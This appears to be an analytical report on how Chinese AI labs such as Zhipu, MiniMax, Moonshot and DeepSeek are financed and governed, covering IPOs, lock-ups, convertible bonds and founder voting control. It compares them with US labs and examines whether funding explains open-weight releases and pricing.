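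MiniMax's shares closed at HK$345 on the first day, up 109%, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026). Selling its 33.5 million new shares at that price would have raised about HK$6 billion more, but the company could hardly have sold that many at HK$345 because very few shares were changing hands.

Cornerstone investors bought about half of MiniMax's offering and nearly 70% of Zhipu's, and could not sell for six months under a lock-up. Early investors, founders and staff couldn't sell either. That left about 5.5% of MiniMax's shares and 2.5% of Zhipu's free to trade, so a small number of buyers could move the price sharply.

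### How MiniMax's founders keep control

Only Yan Junjie and his co-founder, Yun Yeyi, own MiniMax's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. They hold them through their own companies. Everyone else has Class A shares. MiniMax's filing on its controlling shareholders lists 74.1 million Class B and 5 million Class A shares under Yan's control. Yun has 7 million Class B shares.

MiniMax's July share sale brought its total to about 349 million shares. The two founders then had about 25% of the shares and 76% of the votes. Yan alone had about 69% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote.

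Every share carries one vote on five subjects: changes to the company's charter, changes to the rights of a class of shares, the choice of independent directors, the choice of auditors, and a decision to close the company. The founders have only 25% of the votes on these subjects, so other shareholders can outvote them. The five subjects do not include model releases or the size of a research budget.

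The extra votes can also lapse. According to MiniMax's pre-listing filing, founders lose them if they die, leave the board, become unable to serve as directors or transfer the shares. So although MiniMax's shareholders can't remove Yan, they would have a real say in who succeeds him. At DeepSeek, by contrast, Liang's votes would pass to whoever took over his companies.

### What happened when the lock-ups ended

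The first lock-ups at the two companies ended a day apart in July 2026. Zhipu's shares rose 13.35% on 8 July, and MiniMax's fell almost 18% to HK$297.40 on 9 July.

The Zhipu shares that became free to sell belonged to 11 cornerstone investors. 虎嗅网 describes them as mainly state-backed, but its list includes the insurer Taikang Life and Shanghai Gaoyi, a private fund manager. 刘 says only that the largest holder was state-backed and that investors with nearly 70% of the cornerstone shares had publicly promised to keep them. At MiniMax, the potential sellers included venture and private equity firms such as Hillhouse, HSG and IDG, which had paid very little for their shares and have to return money to their own backers. MiniMax's main strategic investors, Alibaba and the games company miHoYo, promised not to sell, and the founders had agreed to wait 12 months before selling.

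Reports differ on how many MiniMax shares came out of lock-up. 李隽 (2026), in *千亿解禁压顶*, counted 107 million, or 34.25% of the company. 刘 cited the investment bank CICC's count of 146 million, and Chan gave 150 million. 虎嗅网 gave 44.85%, which works out to about 141 million.

CICC's count fits MiniMax's filings best. MiniMax had 313.6 million shares, of which 81.1 million were the founders' Class B shares and 232.5 million were Class A. CICC put the release at about 63% of the listed shares, or 146 million Class A shares. The count of 107 million probably leaves out Alibaba's 12.52% stake of about 39 million shares, since adding it also gives 146 million.

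| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Shares released | 25.68 million | About 146 million |
| Part of the company | 5.76% | About 47% |
| Value at 2 July prices | HK$45bn | HK$52bn |
| Main holders released | Cornerstone investors, the largest state-backed | Venture funds, Alibaba, miHoYo |
| Share price that day | Up 13.35% | Down almost 18% |

The two releases were worth about the same amount, but the supply of tradable shares roughly tripled at Zhipu and grew more than ninefold at MiniMax. Even without Alibaba's stake, MiniMax released a third of the company, which would have put downward pressure on its price whoever the owners were. Investor type and release size would therefore have affected prices in the same direction, and two companies are too few to separate their effects. There is also no public record of which venture funds sold, because Hong Kong requires only shareholders with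 5% or more to report their trades.

MiniMax launched its M3 model on 1 June at about twice the price of the previous one, then permanently halved the price a week later. On 6 July the bank Citi cut its forecast for MiniMax's shares, citing the lukewarm response to M3 and doubts about whether users would stay. MiniMax also earned much of its revenue from AI companions, which were about to come under stricter rules, and from video, where 虎嗅网 says independent developers struggle to make money. It kept 25% of its 2025 revenue after direct costs, compared with 41% for Zhipu, which sold coding tools and other models to businesses.

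The timing also suggests that the lock-up was only one reason MiniMax's shares fell. They peaked at HK$1,330 in March and had already fallen 73% a week before the expiry. The drop on 9 July accounts for only about 6% of the fall from the peak. Some investors may have sold early because they knew the date, but the response to M3 and the doubts about the business are enough to explain a long decline.

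Patient shareholders didn't protect Zhipu's share price for long. The company's market value fell by more than 80%, from close to HK$900 billion on 8 July to about HK$158 billion (US$20 billion) at the 20 November price. Its cornerstone investors may well have kept their promises, but other shareholders could still drive the price down. MiniMax's market value fell by about a third, from HK$93 billion when its own lock-up expired to HK$61.8 billion on 7 December.

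A better test of investor type comes on 8 January 2027, when lock-ups end on about 40% of Zhipu's shares. The owners include Meituan, Ant, Tencent, HSG, Hillhouse and Zhipu's own staff, a group much more like the MiniMax group in July. Some of those shares may still be hard to sell, because 224.5 million of Zhipu's 487.6 million shares were unlisted at the end of November. Owners can't trade unlisted shares on the exchange until Zhipu gets them listed.

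### Zhipu's share sales

On 13 July Zhipu sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each to at least six investors and raised HK$31.4 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). It raised about seven times as much as it had in January by selling roughly half as many shares. The buyers got 4.25% of the company.

In September, two months after its previous share sale, Zhipu sold 21.97 million shares at HK$714 each, about 10% below the latest market price, and raised HK$15.7 billion, according to 财新网's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026). In July it had raised twice as much by issuing fewer shares.

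### The bonds due in 2027

In September Zhipu also borrowed 20.14 billion yuan through convertible bonds that pay no interest. Lenders accept this because they can exchange the bonds for shares at a fixed price, here HK$892.50, 12.55% above the market price at the time. If they don't, Zhipu has to repay them in US dollars in 2027.

Zhipu's monthly share return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), shows that the whole loan would convert into 26,365,026 shares. At HK$892.50 per share, that is about HK$23.5 billion of debt.

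If the share price had reached HK$1,200, the lenders could have exchanged HK$23.5 billion of bonds for shares worth HK$31.6 billion, a profit of about HK$8.1 billion. Zhipu would then have repaid the loan without spending any cash.

*智谱港股跌超10%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reported a share price of HK$323.60 on the morning of 20 November. At that price, the same shares are worth only HK$8.5 billion. A lender who converted would give up a claim on HK$100 for shares worth HK$36. Lenders will therefore want their money back unless the share price rises to nearly 2.8 times HK$323.60 before the bonds fall due.

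Zhipu would then need about US$3 billion. It can probably find the money, because it has raised roughly HK$70 billion since July, including the bonds, and would have to keep only a third of that in reserve. But it raised the money to spend on research and growth, and buying chips leaves less for repayment. Its sales are growing fast, and a 财新网 headline in August put its annualised revenue at US$1.6 billion, but most of that has to cover costs.

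If Zhipu spent the money and had to sell shares to repay the bonds, it would need to issue about 73 million new shares at the November price. The buyers would own 13% of the company, whereas the bondholders would have owned 5% if they had converted at HK$892.50. Investors who expect such a sale may sell first, which would lower the price and force Zhipu to issue even more shares. Zhipu's managers therefore have a strong reason to raise the share price before the bonds fall due, or at least to arrange a new loan early.

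MiniMax has a smaller version of the same problem. In July it issued HK$6.5 billion of interest-free convertible bonds, also due in 2027. They equal about 10% of MiniMax's December market value, while Zhipu's bonds equal about 15% of Zhipu's November market value.

### The Shanghai route

A Shanghai listing would let the labs raise money from a second group of shareholders. Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) says the labs also hope for higher valuations at home.

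Since 2019, companies without profits have been able to list on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, under its fifth set of listing standards. All 20 companies that had used these standards by mid-2025 were drug developers, according to 21世纪经济报道's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026). The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) set out on 18 June 2026 how AI model companies could use them. An applicant needs at least one model already in large-scale use, a clear technical lead, the necessary government approvals and a large potential market.

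The full Chinese text from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) also requires applicants to disclose their technical lead, with evidence such as model size, recent rankings, robustness and safety. They must set out a plan for making money and warn investors that research may fail. Their products must comply with rules on national security, personal data and intellectual property, and applicants with business abroad must follow rules on exporting technology and data.

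The text treats safety as one sign of good technology. It doesn't specify any test for dangerous abilities or a minimum score, so an applicant could satisfy it by reporting results on tests it chooses. It still gives investors and the exchange a reason to ask about safety, unlike Hong Kong's financial reporting rules.

The table gives the latest reported steps. Before applying to list, a company goes through "tutoring", in which an investment bank trains the company's managers in securities law and checks its internal controls. The regulator then reviews the work.

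| Lab | Hong Kong | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Listed | Wants to raise 15 billion yuan; shareholders approved the plan on 22 June; tutoring complete |
| MiniMax | Listed | Signed a tutoring agreement with CITIC Securities on 29 May |
| Moonshot | Reportedly applied in early September | Reportedly considering a listing there as well |
| DeepSeek | – | Reportedly preparing to list |

Zhipu first filed for A-share listing tutoring in April 2025, then changed course and listed in Hong Kong. It later withdrew the tutoring filing and registered a new one, according to iTiger's *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances*. On 7 July it denied reports that it had dropped the Shanghai plan (可, 2026, *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*).

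Because Zhipu's share price has fallen, raising 15 billion yuan in Shanghai would now dilute existing shareholders much more. Zhipu had intended to spend 12 billion of that on its main models. At its Hong Kong price of HK$1,660 on 17 June, raising the full 15 billion would have taken about 11 million new shares. At the November price it would take about 54 million, unless investors in Shanghai paid more than those in Hong Kong. The 15 billion yuan is also less than the bond debt, so the listing alone couldn't cover the repayment.

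Moonshot declined to comment on its reported application to list in Hong Kong (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026). Ruberry attributed the company's interest in Shanghai to its need for cash and the long queue to list in Hong Kong (*Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, 2026).

### What minority shareholders can decide

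Zhipu held a shareholder vote on 13 November 2026 about its deals with related parties, such as companies connected to its directors or large shareholders. Such deals can harm other investors, for example if a lab overpays for a major shareholder's services, so shareholders with an interest in the deals couldn't vote.

Zhipu's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026) shows that owners of 192.9 million shares, or 39.6% of the company, had to abstain from voting on the deals. Owners of the remaining 294.7 million shares could vote, and they voted just under half of them. Of the shares voted, 99.99% were in favour and only 3,502 were against.

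At that turnout, minority shareholders with about 71 million shares, or 15% of the company, could have defeated the proposal. But Zhipu had already made the deals, in the first nine months of the year, and was asking shareholders to confirm them. Companies preparing to list on the mainland often ask for this kind of confirmation, so the vote may be a sign that the Shanghai application is moving forward.

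Shareholders had much less say over the September bonds. According to Zhipu's monthly return, they gave their approval at a meeting on 22 June, nearly three months before the board set the terms. The shares had closed at HK$2,094 a few days before the meeting, according to 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). Shareholders couldn't have known that the company would offer to convert its debt at less than half that price.

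MiniMax's directors have similar freedom. In June shareholders let them issue new shares equal to up to 20% of the company without asking again. After the July share and bond sales, MiniMax asked independent shareholders for a new 20% allowance at the September meeting that also considered the Alibaba contracts. Those shareholders could refuse the allowance, but they had no vote on how the board would use the money.

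## How US labs' funding differs

Shareholders in the leading US labs have about as little control as those in MiniMax or DeepSeek. However, the US labs raise far more money, and their main owners include no US equivalent of the city funds that invest in Zhipu. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each given a body with a stated public purpose the power to choose most or all of the company's directors.

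The table compares eight labs in early December 2026, using company filings where they exist. Dollar figures for the Chinese labs use exchange rates of about 6.7 yuan or 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar. The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax include convertible bonds, which the companies may have to repay.

| Lab | Money raised | Main investor types | Who holds the votes | When investors can sell |
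|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About US$133bn in 2026 | Non-profit foundation; platform companies and chipmakers; other private investors; staff | The foundation appoints and removes all directors | After a listing planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | About US$258bn | Public shareholders; cloud and chip suppliers; private investment funds; founders and staff | Founders have 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | In stages over about a year from November 2026 |
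| Google DeepMind | Alphabet pays its costs | Alphabet's public shareholders | Alphabet's founders have about half the votes | Any trading day |
| xAI | SpaceX pays its costs | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk controls SpaceX | SpaceX listed in mid-2026 |
| DeepSeek | About US$23bn | Founder; platform companies; state capital; venture funds; industrial companies | Liang has at least 91.7% | June investors after five years, or sooner if it lists |
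| Moonshot | About US$7.7bn before the October round | Founder; platform companies; venture funds; state capital | Not public | After a listing planned for early 2027, probably with a further 12-month wait |
| Zhipu | About US$11bn | Public shareholders; state capital; platform companies; venture funds | Nobody has a majority; founders and their holding companies had about 30% at the listing | Most remaining early investors from January 2027 |
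| MiniMax | About US$2.7bn since January 2026 | Public shareholders; founders; platform companies; venture funds | The two founders have about 76% | Most early investors since July 2026; founders from January 2027 |

OpenAI's total leaves out everything before 2026, MiniMax's leaves out its private rounds, and DeepSeek's leaves out High-Flyer's early spending. Even so, the four Chinese figures add up to about US$45 billion, well under half of what Anthropic kept from its listing alone.

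### Anthropic's listing and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at US$83 each, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It had already raised US$141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public offering and a US$26 billion private sale to seven technology companies together raised nearly US$120 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about US$117 billion of that, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

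The buyers got about 10.7% of Anthropic. Investors in DeepSeek's October sale got 17.4% of the company for about US$15.7 billion. Anthropic's sale brought in about US$11 billion for each 1% sold, compared with about US$0.9 billion for DeepSeek's.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of shares. The public bought Class A shares, with one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits but normally no vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Class T shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Class E shares let other staff vote on a few matters.

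The founders can choose three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in the company. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors. The trust's shares carry no vote on general shareholder matters, so it influences the company mainly through the directors it elects.

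New share sales can't dilute the founders' 50.1%. At MiniMax, the founders' voting power depends on how many shares they own. If MiniMax doubled its share count by selling ordinary shares to others, its founders' share of the votes would fall from 76% to about 57%.

Outside investors can't overrule Anthropic's founders in an ordinary vote. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he regards the trust as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety.

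Anthropic is also ending its lock-up in stages. Current and former staff and some directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Four more batches of 303 to 353 million shares can be sold between 15 December and 2 February, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). By then, the supply of tradable shares will be about 2.4 times the number sold in the public offering, and another 1.7 billion shares can be sold after the annual results. MiniMax's supply, by contrast, grew more than ninefold in a day. Staged releases should make a sudden fall less likely, but Anthropic's shares still dropped from US$111.50 when trading opened on the first day to under US$90 on 20 November.

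### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI raised US$122 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Amazon. In November it raised another US$11 billion at a valuation of about US$1.25 trillion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. It had hoped to raise US$30 billion at a valuation of US$1.4 trillion or more but lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

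The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through special shares, called Class N shares, that let it appoint and remove every director. In October 2025, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and staff and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board.

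Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. But *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which was written by critics, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who could overrule the company also help to run it.

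Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Like the AI teams at ByteDance and Alibaba, it can rely on profits from other businesses. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of Elon Musk's space company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX presented itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). It then listed at a valuation of US$1.75 trillion, according to BitMEX's *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*. Investors can't buy or sell xAI separately, and a bad year for SpaceX's rocket business could reduce xAI's budget.

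### Cloud suppliers, founders and stock markets

In both countries, cloud companies fund labs that buy computing from them. Amazon has put about US$18 billion into Anthropic and Google about US$33 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least US$110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and US$121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. Amazon can expect about six dollars of sales for every dollar it invested, and Google nearly four, before subtracting the cost of providing the computing.

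Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about US$16.5 billion a year. That is 33 times the highest yearly ceiling MiniMax has proposed for its purchases from Alibaba Cloud, and MiniMax is free to spend less.

Anthropic also depends on cloud companies to sell its models. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. Amazon and Google therefore have considerable commercial leverage over Anthropic even without voting rights, although Anthropic can spread its computing across several suppliers. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it rents chips from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI.

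Some supplier investments add less new money than they seem to. Google and AMD paid US$12.5 billion in the private sale, but Anthropic could already have drawn that much from them under earlier agreements if it met certain conditions. Zinner explains that their purchases reduced the remaining financing by the same amount.

Like Alibaba and Tencent, US technology companies own parts of competing labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI in 2025, about the same share as Alibaba's estimated 22–28% of Moonshot, so the earlier arguments about common ownership also apply in the United States.

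Founders have kept control at Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet, as they have at DeepSeek and MiniMax. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's share structure in a longer American tradition. OpenAI is the exception, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has one seat on the foundation's board and the other directors could vote to remove him.

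Stock-market investors now help pay for labs that spend more than they earn, as Zhipu and MiniMax do. Anthropic fits this description less well because, according to Mowshowitz, it had positive cash flow of US$3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and US$131 billion in hand before the listing. Its reported loss of about US$80 billion came from revaluing notes that investors could exchange for shares, much as preferred shares inflated MiniMax's loss.

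Anthropic's new shareholders are mostly funding computing it has already ordered. About US$70.7 billion of its roughly US$900 billion in commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. If sales grow too slowly to cover those bills, public shareholders will be paying for losses at Anthropic too.

### State money and safety charters

At least Zhipu and DeepSeek clearly differ from US labs in taking money from their own country's government. City and district funds owned 14.6% of Zhipu when it listed, and state investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's October round. US labs also take government money, but the documented example comes from abroad. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was among the main investors in the US$13 billion round that Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025. GIC can ask for information or a good return, but Singapore's government can't grant a US lab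 land or permits in the US, as a Chinese city government can for a lab in its city.

The US government also has power over labs it doesn't own. In 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk and restricted federal use of its products, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for U.S. IPO Amid Race for Public Market Capital* (2026). OpenAI spent nearly a year negotiating its new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general now gets at least 21 days' notice before OpenAI's foundation agrees to a change of control or mission. This is a little like Moonshot having to reorganise before its listing, although California was protecting a charity's assets and China was concerned about offshore ownership.

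Private investors paid for most of the Chinese labs' early work, and these labs, like their US counterparts, did not begin as state investments. Judging by its first backers in 2023, Moonshot was a fairly ordinary start-up by American standards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have safety charters, unlike the Chinese labs and unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, which belong to ordinary for-profit companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI's mission is for artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax appear to have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

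The effects of these charters are hard to separate from the beliefs of the people who wrote them. Founders who worry about dangerous AI are more likely both to set up a trust and to pay for safety research, so labs with trusts could spend more on safety even if the trusts had no effect. If the trust's directors overruled Anthropic's founders in a dispute, that would be much better evidence of the trust's influence.

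### What else could explain differences in behaviour

If US and Chinese labs release models differently or spend different amounts on safety, several things besides funding could be responsible:

- Advanced chips are scarcer in China. A lab without enough of them may publish its weights so that others can run the model for users. It may also do less safety testing because the tests compete with training for the same chips.
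- China's approval process for public chatbots affects a lab's safety work whether its money comes from a city or a venture fund.
- A lab behind the frontier gives away less by publishing its weights, because customers can already buy something better. Its models may also add less danger if stronger ones are widely available.
- US labs have much larger sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about US$50 billion at the end of September 2026, around 50 times DeepSeek's in October. A lab with many paying customers has more to lose from free copies of its model and more income to spend on safety.
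- There are only eight labs in the table, four from each country. If one Chinese lab changes its policy, the result for its group moves by 25 percentage points. And because domestic state capital appears only on the Chinese side, a simple comparison between the countries can't separate its effect from those of Chinese law or the chip shortage.

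## Whether funding explains open releases and prices

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have very different owners, but all four have published the weights of leading models since the start of 2025. In 2026 Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax began to attach tighter conditions to their releases, and in November Zhipu launched its newest model, GLM-5.4, without releasing the weights. Prices have risen at some labs and fallen at others, and the two labs with public shareholders have moved their prices in opposite directions.

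### What the labs published

Most of the early releases used the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The table shows what the lab charges developers in US dollars per million tokens sent to the model and per million tokens of its output.

| Model | Launch | Weights and licence | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Same day, MIT | – |
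| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By June 2026 | Published | – |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Published, modified MIT | – |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.7-Code | 12 June 2026 | Same day, modified MIT | 0.95 / 4 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | 10 days later; large hosting companies need an agreement | 3 / 15 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | About 12 days later | 2 / 10 |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Published, MIT | 0.60 / 2.20 |
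| Zhipu GLM-5 | February 2026 | Published, MIT | 1.00 / 3.20 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 3 days later, MIT | 1.40 / 4.40 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 11 days later; very large hosting companies need a security review | – |
| Zhipu GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Closed at launch | – |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Published, MIT | 0.30 / 1.20 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | Published, MIT | 0.15 / 1.20 |
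| MiniMax M3 | 1 June 2026 | By 17 June, modified MIT | 0.60 / 2.40, soon halved |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December 2026 | Promised for later | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | April 2025 | Same day, Apache 2.0 (similar to MIT) | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | – |

Moonshot tightened its licence terms with K3. The K2 licence only required very large users, such as those with more than US$20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K3 licence requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group has more than US$20 million in annual revenue, to sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

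Zhipu's new condition affects far fewer companies than Moonshot's. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a hosting company needs to pass Zhipu's security review only if its group's annual revenue exceeds US$10 billion, 500 times Moonshot's threshold. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, still came with a plain MIT licence, and by 2 September users had downloaded it nearly five times as often as GLM-5.3.

Zhipu had already kept some models closed before GLM-5.4. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* reported that Zhipu sold GLM-5 Turbo, a faster version of GLM-5, only as a service, but released GLM-5.1 under the MIT license a month later. According to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), GLM-5V-Turbo, which can process images, is also closed. Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026) reported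 that GLM-5.4 launched with closed weights. This goes further because GLM-5.4 is the successor to GLM-5.3, not a variant like the two Turbo models. Zhipu could still publish the weights, as it did days after launching GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

MiniMax has changed its licence terms from model to model. M2.5 had an MIT licence, but its successor M2.7 required written permission for commercial use, according to DataNorth's *MiniMax launches M3*. M3 then came out under a modified MIT licence, according to agentic-up's *MiniMax M3*. MiniMax's video model H3 is free to download, but *Minimax’s State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open* criticised its "unusual restrictions".

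### What US labs publish

OpenAI and Google offer families of open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anthropic sells access to Claude without publishing its weights. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it already had a newer model.

These labs also have very different owners, from OpenAI's non-profit foundation to Anthropic's public shareholders, yet all of them keep their best model closed. The main difference is therefore between the two countries' labs, and funding differences within each country have had much less effect.

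Some American companies have released their best models openly. Meta did so with Llama in 2023, and the start-up Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Both were trying to catch up with larger AI developers, as the Chinese labs are.

### Founders and cloud companies

Funding from a founder may make open release easier, but labs without it have also released their models openly. Liang could give R1 away because he funded DeepSeek himself and cared more about research than sales. Moonshot released K2 while relying on venture funds and Alibaba, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with city funds and stock-market investors among its owners.

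DeepSeek may also have affected what other labs' investors would accept. Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax* argues that R1's low price and open weights pushed competitors to charge less or publish their own weights. If so, Liang's money influenced releases at labs he didn't own, and a comparison of the labs would underestimate its effect. R1 can't fully explain the open releases, because Meta and Alibaba were publishing weights before it came out.

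A cloud company has a different reason to favour open release. It can run an open model on its own servers and charge customers for the computing. Alibaba would gain from this even if it owned no shares in Moonshot, but as the lab's largest documented outside investor, it might also have pressed for a generous licence.

The licences don't look like the result of such pressure. Alibaba's revenue is far above Moonshot's threshold, so it would need an agreement to sell K3 on its cloud. Alibaba and Tencent are both above Zhipu's US$10 billion threshold too. They may have private agreements with the labs, but the public terms restrict cloud companies more than anyone else. Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed, although it could have used an open release to attract cloud customers.

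### State support for open models

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". China's government has reason to want this because open models can spread quickly through Chinese industry, win users abroad and reduce dependence on US suppliers. In *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, the Beijing Municipal Government promoted the model's free licence and its use in government services, finance, manufacturing and healthcare.

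State shareholders don't appear to explain why some labs release their models openly. Zhipu has many city and district investors, but it launched GLM-5.4 as a closed model less than three weeks after Moonshot, which has less documented state money, released K3.1 Pro openly. Government encouragement may still matter, but it reaches all the labs, so it can't explain why one publishes a model and another doesn't.

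Support for Chinese chips doesn't distinguish the labs either. Zhipu documented how to run GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day it published the weights, and MiniMax also tuned M4 for Ascend.

### Public shareholders and prices

Public shareholders might want closed models and higher prices, because other companies can host an open model and compete for the lab's customers, which makes it hard for the lab to charge much.

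Zhipu's prices fit the prediction. GLM-5.2 cost about 40% more than GLM-5 did a few months earlier, although the two models are nearly the same size. 虎嗅网 reports that Zhipu kept its sales volume after raising prices in 2026.

MiniMax has the same kind of shareholders but couldn't sustain a higher price. It doubled the price for M3 but offered half price for the first week, then made a permanent cut as that week ended, so customers probably didn't pay the full price for long. The lower price was the same as MiniMax had charged for M2 in 2025, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. M3 needs more computing than M2 because it uses 23 billion parameters to process each token, compared with M2's 10 billion.

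The largest price increase in the table came from Moonshot, which has no public shareholders. K3 cost more than three times as much as K2.7-Code (priced in clauday's *Kimi K2.7-Code*). Part of the increase probably reflects the cost of running a model with 2.8 times as many parameters. Moonshot then charged a third less for K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek, which also has no public shareholders, raised its prices in August.

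Open weights haven't pushed prices down to the cheapest host's level either. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose between companies hosting the same model, seven companies offered K3 soon after its release, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Nine offered GLM-5.2, almost all at one price, even though its MIT licence let them charge whatever they liked. These models need a lot of expensive hardware, so hosts may have little room to undercut each other. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro, at US$2 and US$10, cost the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

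### What share prices can't show

Zhipu's shares rose 12.62% on 17 June 2026, when it published GLM-5.2's weights in China, and 26.14% the next day, according to 财新网. The sequence of events doesn't support the conclusion that investors wanted an open release.

On Saturday 13 June, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 and promised to publish it under an MIT licence. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that the shares rose 32.8% to HK$1,457 on Monday, which implies a Friday close of about HK$1,097. By Thursday they were at HK$2,094, a gain of HK$997 in four trading days. About HK$380 of that gain came before the weights were available.

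Share prices respond mainly to unexpected news, and investors had known about the licence since Saturday, so it was probably not the main reason Zhipu's shares moved on Wednesday and Thursday. There was other news at the time. Anthropic had just suspended access to its best models after a US export-control order, which made Chinese alternatives more attractive. Zhipu also completed a step towards its Shanghai listing on 17 June, and GLM-5.2 did very well in a coding ranking. Few Zhipu shares were free to trade, which would have magnified the effect of any of this news.

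MiniMax's shares fell 15.71% on the day it launched M3, even though it had promised to publish the model's weights within about ten days. Investors could have disliked M3's price or quality and still approved of open release. They could also have liked GLM-5.2 but thought a closed version would earn more.

A price rise also doesn't show that shareholders asked for anything. Better evidence would be a shareholder proposal, a record of a meeting with a large investor, or a manager's statement that investors had changed the company's licence policy.

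The Moonshot case has a similar problem. The company published K3's weights on 27 July, while it was closing one funding round and seeking investors for the next. Daily sales had risen at least sixfold since the launch, according to a source cited in *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. Private investors were clearly willing to fund an open model, but they may have invested because of K3's quality or sales.

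The timing also doesn't show that Moonshot planned the release around the funding round. Crypto Briefing's *Moonshot AI Ships Kimi K2.7-Code* counted that model as the fifth K2 release in under a year. K3 and K3.1 Pro brought the total to seven releases between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one every 11 weeks. If the releases were evenly spaced, any funding round in that period would have closed within six weeks of one.

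### Competition, trust and scarce chips

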